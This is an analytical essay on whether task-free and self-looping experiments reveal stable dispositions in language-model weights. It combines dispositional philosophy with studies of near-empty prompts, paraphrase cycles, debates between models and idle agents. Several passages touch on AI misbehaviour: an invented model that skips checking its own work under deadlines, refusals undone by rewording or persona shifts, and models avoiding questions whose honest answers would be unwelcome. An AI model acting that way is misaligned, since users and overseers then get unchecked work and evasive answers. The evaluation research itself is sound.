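Persistence could mean that runs reach the same end state from different starts. If a researcher begins one closed-loop run with a recipe, another with a legal notice and another with a joke, and all of them end in the same sort of text, the starting texts can't explain the ending. But the runs also share the instruction that the software applies at each round and the chat template around it. An end state is a text T* for which P(T*) = T*, and P includes that instruction as well as the weights, so the researcher has to change the instruction too before attributing the end state to the weights. If models from several developers reach the same end state, the likelier explanation is something they share, such as the task or similar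 training text.

Persistence could also mean that a behaviour returns after a disturbance. Suppose a model has been courteous for twenty turns, the researcher inserts a rude exchange, and the model is courteous again by the twenty-third turn. The model may be correcting itself, but it may also be continuing the twenty courteous turns, which are still in the context. Ward and colleagues distinguish stationary traits, which stay the same over an interaction, from reflective traits, which mirror the model's earlier behaviour in that interaction. They found that truthfulness and harmfulness could be either, depending on the context.

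Beckmann and Butlin investigated what carries a character from one turn to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an open model, had drifted into speaking as a conscious being. They kept the text unchanged but shifted the cache entries for the model's own earlier turns about 15% towards its ordinary assistant behaviour. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The experiment was small and they describe it as preliminary, but in that one conversation the model's own past turns were helping to keep the character going. A stricter disturbance test would replace the whole history with one that displays the opposite behaviour and check whether the original behaviour comes back.

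The best substitute is a difference between models under identical input. If the context and the sampling settings are the same and two models still behave differently over many runs, only the weights can account for it:

p(B | c, w₁) ≠ p(B | c, w₂).

Konopka and Benzer's flies provided the same kind of evidence, because the strains lived in one laboratory and differed in one gene. But the comparison explains only a difference in behaviour, not the behaviour. If two models both flatter users in 60% of conversations, comparing them would show nothing unusual. A difference may also hold only for the one c tested, which is why *EigenBench* (2025), a comparison of five models under five persona prompts, measured how much of the variance was due to the model rather than the prompt. Commercial chatbots also rarely receive identical input, since each company adds its own hidden system prompt.

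### Entrainment and temperature compensation

Prompting a model differs from entraining a biological clock, because the effect of entrainment outlasts the cue. A traveller who has adapted to Tokyo time and then moves into a windowless room drifts away from it only gradually. A system prompt that asks for formal English leaves nothing behind, because the next call without it starts from the same weights. Within one conversation the formality may outlast the instruction, but only because the formal answers are still in the context. The prompt's effect is closer to what John Hill saw when he opened and shut his bookcase on the sensitive plant. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, does leave a lasting trace. But it does so by altering the weights, which is more like changing the genes behind a biological clock than resetting the clock.

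Temperature compensation has no counterpart in a behaviour that stays steady across sampling temperatures. Heat acts on the workings of the clock itself, whereas sampling temperature leaves the network's computation alone and acts only on the last step. The network gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

When there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88% at a sampling temperature of T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. The rate changes with temperature unless the scores are tied. Almost every behaviour would therefore fail a requirement that its rate stay constant across sampling temperatures.

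Evidence for an internal biological clock is convincing partly because the clock keeps nearly the same period when the temperature changes, although such a change could easily upset it. This is called temperature compensation. A language model's behaviour might likewise stay the same when a researcher rewords the question, translates it or reorders the answer options. But such a test varies the context instead of emptying it, so it is not a free run.

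### Dispositions that never show

A free run looks for behaviour that actually occurs. Yet a glass can be fragile for a hundred years and never break. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) puts it, nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. What matters is what the object would do, and many philosophers once thought that this was the whole story. On the simple conditional analysis,

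x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s.

The philosopher C. B. Martin showed that this is false. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, illustrates the problem with a sorcerer who is fond of a particular glass. The glass is an exact duplicate of the other fragile glasses from the same production line, and the sorcerer has done nothing to it. But if anything strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough, so it wouldn't break. Lewis holds that the glass is fragile all the same, because exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. His repair, slightly simplified, is that a fragile glass has some intrinsic property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break if the glass kept the property for long enough after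 being struck. This property is the causal basis of the glass's fragility.

*Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) describes cases that this repair doesn't cover. Arsenic is poisonous, but someone who has taken dimercaprol may swallow it and live. The arsenic keeps its causal basis throughout, but the antidote changes the body so that the poison no longer has its usual effect. Redefining a poison as something that kills in the absence of any antidote to any poison doesn't solve the problem. A person who has taken dimercaprol and is then bitten by a cobra will die of the venom, and the new definition can't explain the death because an antidote to some poison was present.

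The distinction between finks and antidotes applies fairly well to models. A prompt cannot change the weights, so if the causal basis of a tendency lies in the weights, a prompt that stops the behaviour must be an antidote rather than a fink. Suppose a model tends to volunteer political opinions, and a company's system prompt forbids it to discuss politics. The model still has the tendency, and the behaviour will return if someone deletes that instruction.

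Post-training is a harder case. If developers train a model to decline requests that the base model would have met, it is unclear whether the old tendency is gone or only suppressed. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird argue that a person does not have a disposition to follow a rule if other dispositions prevent it from showing and those dispositions are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent. By that reasoning, the trained model no longer has the old tendency. Lewis, however, accepted that one thing can have two opposite dispositions at once, as long as one of them is finkish. An evaluator may not need to choose between these views, because if a mild rewording of the request brings the old behaviour back, that behaviour is a risk on either view.

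A minimal prompt is a problem for the free-running test because it removes the stimulus along with the cues. A glass that sits unbroken on a shelf may still be fragile. Similarly, if a model given no topic never mentions fraud, that is no evidence about what it would do if someone asked for help with a fraud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Barbara Vetter that leaves out stimuli and identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone, so that a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough share of the relevant cases. Bird (2020), in *Possibility and the analysis of dispositions*, replies that we need stimuli to tell apart dispositions with the same manifestation. For example, one model may apologise when a user corrects it, and another when a user is upset. Their apologies could be word for word the same, and a free run would remove both triggers.

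### Two invented models

Model A leaves out the final check of its work in 90% of runs when the prompt mentions a deadline, and in 2% of runs otherwise. An evaluator who runs it with a minimal prompt rarely sees the omission and concludes that the behaviour came from the prompt. This is true in a sense, but mentioning a deadline is not an instruction to skip anything, and a different model might respond by checking more carefully. Model A's weights determine both rates, and therefore how much a deadline changes its behaviour.

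If a share q of real tasks mention a deadline, the rate in use will be

0.90q + 0.02(1 − q).

Model A skips the check on 90% of tasks with deadlines and 2% of tasks without them. With the same weights, it would skip 6.4% of checks at a firm where 5% of tasks have deadlines and 54.8% in a newsroom where 60% do. On a test without deadlines, it looks exactly like a model that skips the check 2% of the time whatever the circumstances. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) says more generally that outputs under sampled conditions "do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them".

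Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the same complaint about existing measures of model tendencies, which often boil down to a single rate that depends on the mix of situations in the test. Their remedy is to estimate the tendency separately from what each test item demands. They suppose that a model has some level θ of a tendency, and that it will probably succeed on an item if θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Apart from a scaling factor,

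P(success) = σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits. In one of their examples, a model with a liking for red has to pick the pot with more money in it. The red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model's choices over many such items give an estimate of θ that doesn't depend so heavily on which items were in the test. Estimates from one benchmark also predicted behaviour on tasks that the researchers had held back. An evaluator of Model A would learn far more from an analysis like this, with and without deadlines, than from a free run.

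Model B writes about mathematics in 25% of runs with an empty prompt, but never when it has a real task on another subject. Suppose that other models given the same empty prompt hardly ever do this. Model B then passes the free-running test, because the behaviour persists without a cue and is not common to all models. The result does reflect the weights, perhaps because mathematical documents often followed the start-of-text marker in training. But if one context in ten thousand is empty in ordinary use, this habit accounts for only 0.0025% of the model's outputs. Model B has a disposition to write about mathematics when the prompt is empty. Describing it as interested in mathematics would suggest much more, including that it brings up mathematics during real tasks on other subjects, which it never does.

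The same test works better for biologists because a biological clock runs without a stimulus and usually doesn't need the daily cycle of light to keep going. Refusing, flattering and checking one's work are responses, so they only occur when there is something to respond to. A free run is a sensible way to find out what a model does without a task, which is worth knowing about an agent that sits idle between jobs, but it reveals little about how a model treats its users.

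### Weights or character

The same weights can produce a patient tutor and, on request, a convincing villain. A chatbot's courtesy might therefore belong to the weights or to the assistant character they usually produce. Beckmann and Butlin, who ask which entity in a language model might count as a mind, use "persona" for a stable, recurring set of dispositions that people can recognise as a character.

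Lewis's principle that duplicates share their dispositions favours attributing dispositions to the weights rather than to a character. Two copies of the same weights on different servers have the same dispositions, whatever text each is producing, whereas a character exists only while some text elicits it. Lewis also warns against attributing a disposition to a thing when it depends on outside help. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis argues that the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother, not to Willie. A model that is courteous only while its system prompt requires it is much like Willie, because its courtesy depends on something outside it.

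The case for treating the character as the individual is that it makes behaviour easier to predict. The philosopher David Chalmers objects to treating the model as the individual partly because its behaviour varies wildly between contexts, whereas the assistant's behaviour is fairly coherent. There is also some evidence from inside models. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on an internal signal that tracks which tasks a model prefers. For writing a phishing email, the signal is weak in the default assistant but strong in an "evil" persona of the same model. The preferences found in the same weights therefore depend on which character is active.

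Asking the model what "I" refers to won't settle the matter. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify "I" with their weights, a single instance, the whole model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Because training can produce any of these five answers, a model giving one of them is not much evidence that it is correct.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we write the character, k, into the formula:

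p(B | c, w) = Σ p(k | c, w) · p(B | k, c, w),

with the sum running over characters. This is a simplification, since Beckmann and Butlin find only partial evidence that characters are separate and don't shade into one another. The weights determine both factors, the chance that a context brings up each character and the way each character then behaves. Suppose the assistant refuses 99% of fraudulent requests and another character refuses 10%. In a context that brings up the assistant 95% of the time, the model refuses about 95% of requests. In an odd context that brings it up only half the time, the figure falls to about 55%, although neither character has changed its conduct.

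The odd context is an antidote if the disposition to refuse belongs to the weights, but a fink if the disposition belongs to the assistant character, because the context then removes the thing that was disposed to refuse. We can't tell from outputs alone whether the character changed or the same character behaved differently.

The choice also affects how to set up a free run. If the researcher keeps the chat template, an empty message usually brings out the assistant persona, but the template is itself a cue. If the researcher removes it, the model may continue c₀ as if it were a web page, and the researcher may be studying behaviour that the chatbot's users never see.

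## Experiments that strip the prompt to almost nothing

A prompt of a word or two, with no chat template, is about as close as a language model gets to the dark room of a free-running test. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave such prompts to 16 models from four families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS). They used only models with public weights, which they could run without a company's hidden system prompt.

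### Thirty-six openings without a topic

Kwon and Zou wrote 36 short openings, six in each of six styles. Some are conversational ("Actually,"), and others introduce a piece of reasoning ("Let's break this down."). Some express a vague wish ("I want to talk about something.") or ask a vague question ("Shall we explore something?"). Others sound like the start of a research abstract ("This study analyzes"), and the last six are only punctuation. For each sample, they picked one opening at random and let the model continue for up to 4,096 tokens. They collected 16,000 texts per model, 256,000 in total, and used one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, to label them by subject.

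The families wrote about different things. Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) made up more than half of GPT-OSS's texts, compared with 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote the least about these two subjects and the most about literature (9.1%). Religious texts made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's samples and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because its training data included many exam papers. The texts also differed in how advanced they were. Claude 4.5 Opus, as grader, rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's, although a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found smaller differences.

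All the models received the same set of openings at the same sampling temperature, so the differences between families must come from the weights. These differences let a simple classifier identify the right family from a single text 80.4% of the time, but the exact model only 49.6% of the time.

Comparing the families can't explain what they have in common. Mathematics and programming were among the top five subjects for all four, which Kwon and Zou take as a sign that the training data contain a lot of both. But some of the mathematics may come from the openings, since "Let's think step by step." is a natural way to begin solving a problem. The openings can't account for all of it, because both subjects also ranked near the top after bare punctuation.

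To check whether the results depended on their choice of openings, Kwon and Zou split the 36 into two halves, ten times over, with three openings of each style in each half. They compared the subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The average was 0.064, about the same as the divergence between the two GPT-OSS models (0.06). This is reassuring, but every half had the same mix of styles, so the check could not detect an effect of style. When they compared the styles directly, they found that openings in the manner of a research abstract drew more medicine and biology. The published percentages are in effect averages over the 36 openings,

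average rate of B = (1/36) Σ p(B | cᵢ, w),

and a set with more abstracts and fewer conversational openings would have given different ones.

The labels also needed checking, because GPT-OSS-120B was labelling output from its own model family. Kwon and Zou had a Gemini and a Claude model label a subset of about 33,000 texts as well. All three models gave the same label only 63% of the time, but each classified more than half of GPT-OSS's output as mathematics or programming.

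In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how long a prompt's influence lasts by following two different prompts with the same human-written text and comparing the model's internal states along it. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7. With α = 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about 6% of what it was after 10. But Kwon and Zou's models wrote their own continuations, so an opening of two or three words could still affect the subject of several thousand. If "This study analyzes" leads a model to write "the effect of aspirin", the next thousand tokens will probably be about aspirin, even if the opening itself has little remaining influence.

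Some runs became repetitive. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5% of the text. This happened in 1.9% of DeepSeek's texts, 10.3% of Qwen's and 6.8% overall. Over 96% of these texts kept repeating until they reached the token limit. Qwen typically wrote more than 6,000 characters before it started repeating, so more runs might well have become repetitive under a higher limit. More than a quarter of the repetitive texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained courtesies such as "let me know" or "feel free to", although there was no user.

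### Putting the chat template back

When Kwon and Zou put their openings inside a standard chat template, the models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted. Given "Let's think step by step.", for example, a model might ask what the user would like to think through. These replies are reasonable for an assistant, but they contain no essay or program to classify by subject.

The template also makes answers to ordinary requests less varied. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most of the metaphors were a river or a weaver. Without it, they also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared prompts with and without the template on five models and nine tasks. The answers varied less with the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When they replaced the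 template's special markers with meaningless ones, it made only a modest difference. Answers were more alike even with just the plain words "user" and "assistant" than with the bare instruction.

The template is therefore a strong cue, but it is also the setting in which the assistant normally operates. The habit of asking what the user wants appears with the template and mostly disappears without it, yet the template contains no instruction to ask questions. Post-training built the habit into the weights, and the template triggers it. Similarly, the rhythm in Akman and colleagues' computer model of an alga stopped in darkness because one of the simulated clock genes needed light.

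Kwon and Zou warn against treating how often a model writes about a topic as a measure of its competence. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest rate of the four families, but they say it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests. The example is weak support, because they give no scores and the benchmark they cite dates from 2023, before GPT-OSS existed. The warning is still sensible, because a legal question supplies the topic, so a model's answer doesn't depend on how often it would have raised the topic itself. The counts also don't show that GPT-OSS would bring up programming in a conversation about gardening. The invented Model B, for example, didn't bring mathematics into its real tasks.

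### From free writing to forced choice

Free runs would be more useful if a model's behaviour without a task predicted its choices when it had one. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Revealed Preferences* with 20 models from ten providers. They first asked each model 20 times to write about anything it wanted. The 400 essays were very similar. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 84% of them contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention.

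They also gave the models some "free time" with a terminal and web access. This lasted up to ten turns, much shorter than some experiments with task-free agents. Here the models differed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Neither request named a subject, so what a model does when it is free depends partly on the tools it has.

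For the forced choice, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B read free essays and write questions that might have prompted them. An essay on the hidden complexity of fungi, for instance, became a chatty question about what makes fungi so special. They used 20 of these, which they called "leisure" questions, alongside 180 real questions from Quora in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions, 180 of which included a leisure question. For each pair, it had to name the question it preferred and then answer it.

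The analysis gives each question a score β and fits

P(model picks A) = σ(β_A − β_B + α),

where A is the question shown first, σ is the S-shaped function from the formula for model tendencies, and α absorbs any habit of picking the first option. Wang and colleagues converted the scores to the Elo scale used in chess. Leisure questions came top for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically over 600 points, which means that the favourite would win 97% of the time.

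So the free essays predicted what models in general would choose. But all 20 models answered the same leisure questions, so the result doesn't show that GPT 5.4's essays predict its choices any better than another model's essays would.

The models may also have been responding to who wrote the questions. Llama wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the others, and Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. A preference for machine writing in general, not just their own, would explain why 19 other models liked Llama's questions.

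In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films, and found that the models shared a preference for machine-written text. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas human judges did so 36% of the time. Any extra preference for a model's own text was too small to detect (about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero). The experiment used older models and had them read sales copy and summaries, so the size of the effect may not carry over to short questions.

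There is also evidence against this explanation. Llama had instructions to make its questions messy and casual, and real Quora questions to imitate. A person picked the real questions, rejecting any with bad grammar or unclear phrasing. The leisure questions were therefore probably no more polished than the real ones. But models may recognise machine writing by something other than polish, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the author from that of the subject. Having Llama rewrite the 180 real questions in the same casual style would help. If the models still preferred the leisure questions, the subjects would be the likelier reason. Even then, the models might prefer those subjects because they are inoffensive. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and honest answers about leisure subjects such as fungi upset few people.

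Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came closer to testing each model's choices against its own free answers. They asked three Claude models, 300 times each, what they wanted to talk about. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room had letters on that model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters per session on its favourite topics and about two in each of the other rooms. Claude Sonnet 4 read 9.8 on its favourites and two or three in each of the others. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, favourites made up 26% of the letters it read, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

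The free answers thus predicted the choices of two of the three models, but the alternatives were chores and criticism, and another model's favourite topics would have been a harder test. Payment also changed the choices. When entering the criticism room earned 20 coins and the favourites room 2, Sonnet 4 read more criticism than favourites, while Opus 4 still read slightly more of its favourites.

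The favourites depended on the wording of the request. When Tagliabue and Dung invited Opus 4 to talk about any topic it liked, the words that came up most were "liminal" and "spaces" (liminal spaces are in-between places). When they asked what it would *most* like to talk about or work on, the top word was "consciousness".

### Base models and post-trained models

Wang and colleagues had no base models to test, so they couldn't tell whether the preferences came from pretraining or post-training. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared a post-trained model with its base model on prompts that specify a task but leave the subject open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They used eight of these prompts, covering categories from sports to philosophers, and sampled 50 answers to each from both models. On all eight, the post-trained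 model gave its most common choice more often than the base model gave its own, and it named fewer different things.

They also looked for signs that the post-trained model had settled on a subject before it began to write. To do this, they started its answer for it with a few words on a subject of their own, such as "Haggis is". They then measured the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

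which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads its probability over more of them. Entropy was higher when "Haggis is" followed the open request for a food than when it followed a request to describe haggis. In the base model it was lower after the open request. Asvin G. and Lindsey's explanation is that the post-trained model had already picked a different food and the inserted words conflicted with its choice, whereas the base model had no plan and the words simply narrowed its options.

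The request for a food doesn't favour any particular one, so a strong tendency to pick the same food has to come from somewhere else. The base model had the same pretraining but concentrates its answers less, which points to post-training. This comparison is better evidence about the weights than a list of subjects from a single model, but the chat format may also contribute. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text without a template. An entropy of 1.74 is like choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens. Some of that gap arises because the model didn't write the web text, but Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the assistant format also lowers entropy by itself. Kwon and Zou left out the template, which may have made their models' answers less concentrated than they would be in a chat.

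Near-empty prompts are most useful for finding things nobody thought to ask about. One of Llama's repetitive texts contained links to Facebook and Instagram accounts that worked when Kwon and Zou checked them in January 2026, which an ordinary benchmark would probably have missed. Giving several models the same openings is also a sound way to show that their weights differ. Showing that a model favours a subject in general is much harder, because its choice of subject can change with the style of the opening, the template, the tools or the word "most". None of the 36 openings tests whether a model will refuse a request.

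## Experiments that let models run on their own output

When a model writes a long answer to a two-word prompt, its context soon contains far more of its own text than the researcher's. A closed-loop run reduces the researcher's share further, because each new input is the model's previous output.

Such a run is an iteration, Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ), and a pocket calculator can show two ways an iteration behaves. Pressing the cosine key repeatedly, with angles in radians, brings the display to 0.739 whatever the starting number. This is a fixed point, a value that the operation returns unchanged. Pressing the reciprocal key repeatedly turns 4 into 0.25, then 4, then 0.25 again. Almost every starting number gives a two-step cycle like this, but the two numbers in it depend on the start.

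An attractor is a state or repeating cycle that a process settles into from many starting points, which are called its basin. A calculator's cosine key, pressed repeatedly, has one attractor, and every number is in its basin. The reciprocal key has none, because each starting number keeps its own cycle. Because sampling is random, a language model is more likely to settle into a family of similar texts than into one exact text. The instruction repeated each round may shape that family as much as the weights do.

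### The paraphrase cycle

The clearest cycle so far comes from a study by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that gave models free time). Eight models paraphrased human-written English sentences, then paraphrased the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In GPT-4o mini's seventh version, the filibuster was a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority. In the eighth, it was a "protection" against "overpowering" the minority, and in the ninth it was back to "safeguard" and "dominating".

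To measure the cycle, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Dividing this count by the length of the longer text, the usual way to normalise it, gives a distance d between 0 (identical) and 1. Their periodicity score compares each text with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_{M−2})] / (M − 2),

where M is the number of texts. Suppose a model paraphrases a single word and produces *huge, vast, large, vast, large, vast*. It takes three edits to turn *huge* into *large*, which has five letters, so the first distance is 0.6. The other three are zero, and τ = 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85.

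A model that got stuck and produced *huge, vast, vast, vast, vast, vast* would score 0.75. In a longer run both scores would approach 1, so the score alone can't distinguish a two-step cycle from a fixed point. Wang and colleagues also compared every round with every other round, and found that the even-numbered texts resembled one another, as did the odd-numbered ones. Llama 3 70B had the weakest cycle in English, scoring 0.60, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86.

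The cycle was hard to break. It continued when Wang and colleagues randomly picked one of four differently worded instructions each round, and when they switched between models. Raising the sampling temperature made the texts vary more, but the cycle continued until the output became nonsense. In a separate test, they edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

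Some of this regularity comes from the procedure. In each round the model wrote ten paraphrases, and the researchers used the most probable one as the input for the next round. When they picked one at random instead, the cycle weakened.

The length of the cycle depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous paraphrase and asked it to write something different from both texts, the cycle had three steps instead of two. The instruction ruled out the last two versions, so the most recent wording the model could return to was from three rounds back. The researchers also found two-step cycles in other tasks that a model can undo, with scores of 0.87 for translating back and forth, 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.65 for making it more formal.

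Paraphrasing is therefore more like the reciprocal key than the cosine key. The task produces the two-step cycle because it is reversible, and the starting sentence supplies the meaning. Aschoff's finch had a 22-hour period although nothing in its surroundings lasted 22 hours, but an experimenter can change the period of the paraphrasing cycle from two to three by rewriting the instruction. The models may still contribute the choice of words, but they partly share even that. Llama 3 8B assigned higher probability to the other models' paraphrases as the rounds went on, which suggests that they were all moving towards wording that is probable under many models.

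Removing the instruction doesn't necessarily reveal more individual behaviour. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, with no instructions or chat template. Each model received only the other's latest output, which was at most 50 tokens long. Each conversation started with a sentence from a novel, a news report, a scientific paper, Wikipedia or GPT-4o. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models fell into repetition within 25 turns per model. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of sentences about going to the local pharmacy, library and bank.

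Repetition was the end state from many different starting points, so it counts as an attractor. But Kwon and Zou saw runs of repeated phrases in all four model families they studied, and Maiti and colleagues used the same pair of models throughout. Their result is evidence of a weakness that many models share.

### Debates between copies of one model

Finding end states that differ between models requires running several models in the same loop. Ko and Geiping (2026) did this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using debates on 20 subjects, from zoos to the death penalty. In the self-play condition, two copies of one model debated each other for 20 turns (ten for Claude Opus 4.5, to save money), with one instructed to support a position and the other to oppose it.

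Ko and Geiping used a separate program to convert each reply into a list of 384 numbers, treated as a point in space, with replies of similar content and style lying close together. They then subtracted each subject's average from its replies, so that a debate about zoos wouldn't look different from one about the death penalty merely because it mentioned animals. On their plots, the models' replies start close together and move towards different regions as the debates go on.

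Their separation score compares the last replies of model A with those of the model whose last replies are nearest, B:

S(A) = (average squared distance between A's points and B's points) / W_A,

where W_A is the spread of A's points, measured as their average squared distance from their own centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of a separate region, because B's points are then further away than A's own spread.

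Unfortunately, the score is always at least 1. The average squared distance between two clouds of points is the sum of both spreads and the squared distance D between their centres, so

S(A) = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A.

Two clouds that lay exactly on top of each other and had the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that, so their scores aren't evidence that they have their own regions. They still may, because a low score can also mean that B's points are tightly packed.

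A better test is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. Ko and Geiping got a score of 0.066 when they grouped the last replies by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by subject. The score for grouping by model is small, but it was higher than any they got in 1,000 shuffles of the labels. So the models differ, but their replies overlap a lot.

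"Attractor" may also be too strong a word for some of these regions. In five of the eight models, debates on different subjects were further apart at the last turn than at the first. A process that settles into one state from many starting points should bring the debates closer together.

Ko and Geiping also replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with a neutral role, and the models still separated. When they repeated some of the debates three times with different random choices, the repeats ended in similar places. The neutral version was still a discussion of a controversial subject, so these checks don't show whether the same regions would appear in a conversation about something like cooking.

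The regions correspond to recognisable habits. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated each turn for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for comments about the conversation itself, and the next highest, Qwen 3.5, averaged 0.12. Grok 4.1 agreed with its partner least (0.12), and Nemotron was one of the most agreeable (0.84).

Ko and Geiping then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner. A score of 0 means that a model ended where it does when paired with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it ended where its partner usually does. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and Gemini Flash 0.54. All five of Haiku's partners moved further towards it than it moved towards them, although for Qwen 3.5 the difference was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, 0.67, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini.

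On average, two models' end points were 24% closer together when the models talked to each other than when each talked to itself. Most models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's usual end point, though some of this is the ordinary scatter between subjects. A self-play end point is therefore only a rough guide to what a model does with another partner, including a human user, who is probably less predictable than any of these models.

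### Agents with no task

Unlike debaters, the agents in Szeider's 18 runs had no set subject. He ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles per run. The agent could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only when the agent wrote first. Its final response in each cycle became a note to itself for the next one.

Szeider found three patterns of behaviour. In seven runs the agent gave itself a project. One agent, based on OpenAI's o3, read up on ant colonies, designed an algorithm with "negative pheromones" to mark routes to avoid, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by thinking through what the program would do. In four runs the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes. In the other seven runs the agent wrote philosophy about its own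 nature.

Szeider labelled all three GPT-5 runs and all three o3 runs as projects, and all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs as philosophy. If he had shuffled his 18 labels at random among the runs, only about one model in eleven would have received the same label three times, but three of the six did. This is good evidence that the models differ, although the categories come from the same 18 runs and need testing on new ones.

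The sampling temperature was between 0 and 0.2, which would make repeated runs of one model more alike than at ordinary settings. The low temperature can't fully explain how alike the runs were, because Grok 4's three runs at temperature 0 showed three different patterns.

In the system prompt, Szeider told the agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and that it "must proactively choose what to explore". He also told it that it existed in cycles, that its memories persisted, and that its notes were private. If an agent is told to explore and has little to look at except its own memory, it is an obvious subject for itself. This may be why 11 of the 18 agents studied themselves, but it doesn't explain why none of the GPT-5 or o3 agents did, since they had the same prompt. Szeider used only one version of the prompt, so we don't know whether Claude Opus 4.1 would still have turned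 to philosophy if it had been told to keep busy.

The loop was also not fully closed, because the operator could reply to the agents' messages. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 sent 0.7, so the Claude agents received much more text from outside. In one Claude Opus run, the agent asked about winning conditions in game theory, and the operator replied that their game wasn't infinite because he was mortal. The agent then concluded that scarcity creates significance. Szeider describes this as the most significant insight of the run, but much of the idea came from the operator.

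### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known end state of a closed loop comes from Claude. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's tests and behaviour, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's researchers had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Over 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times each, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

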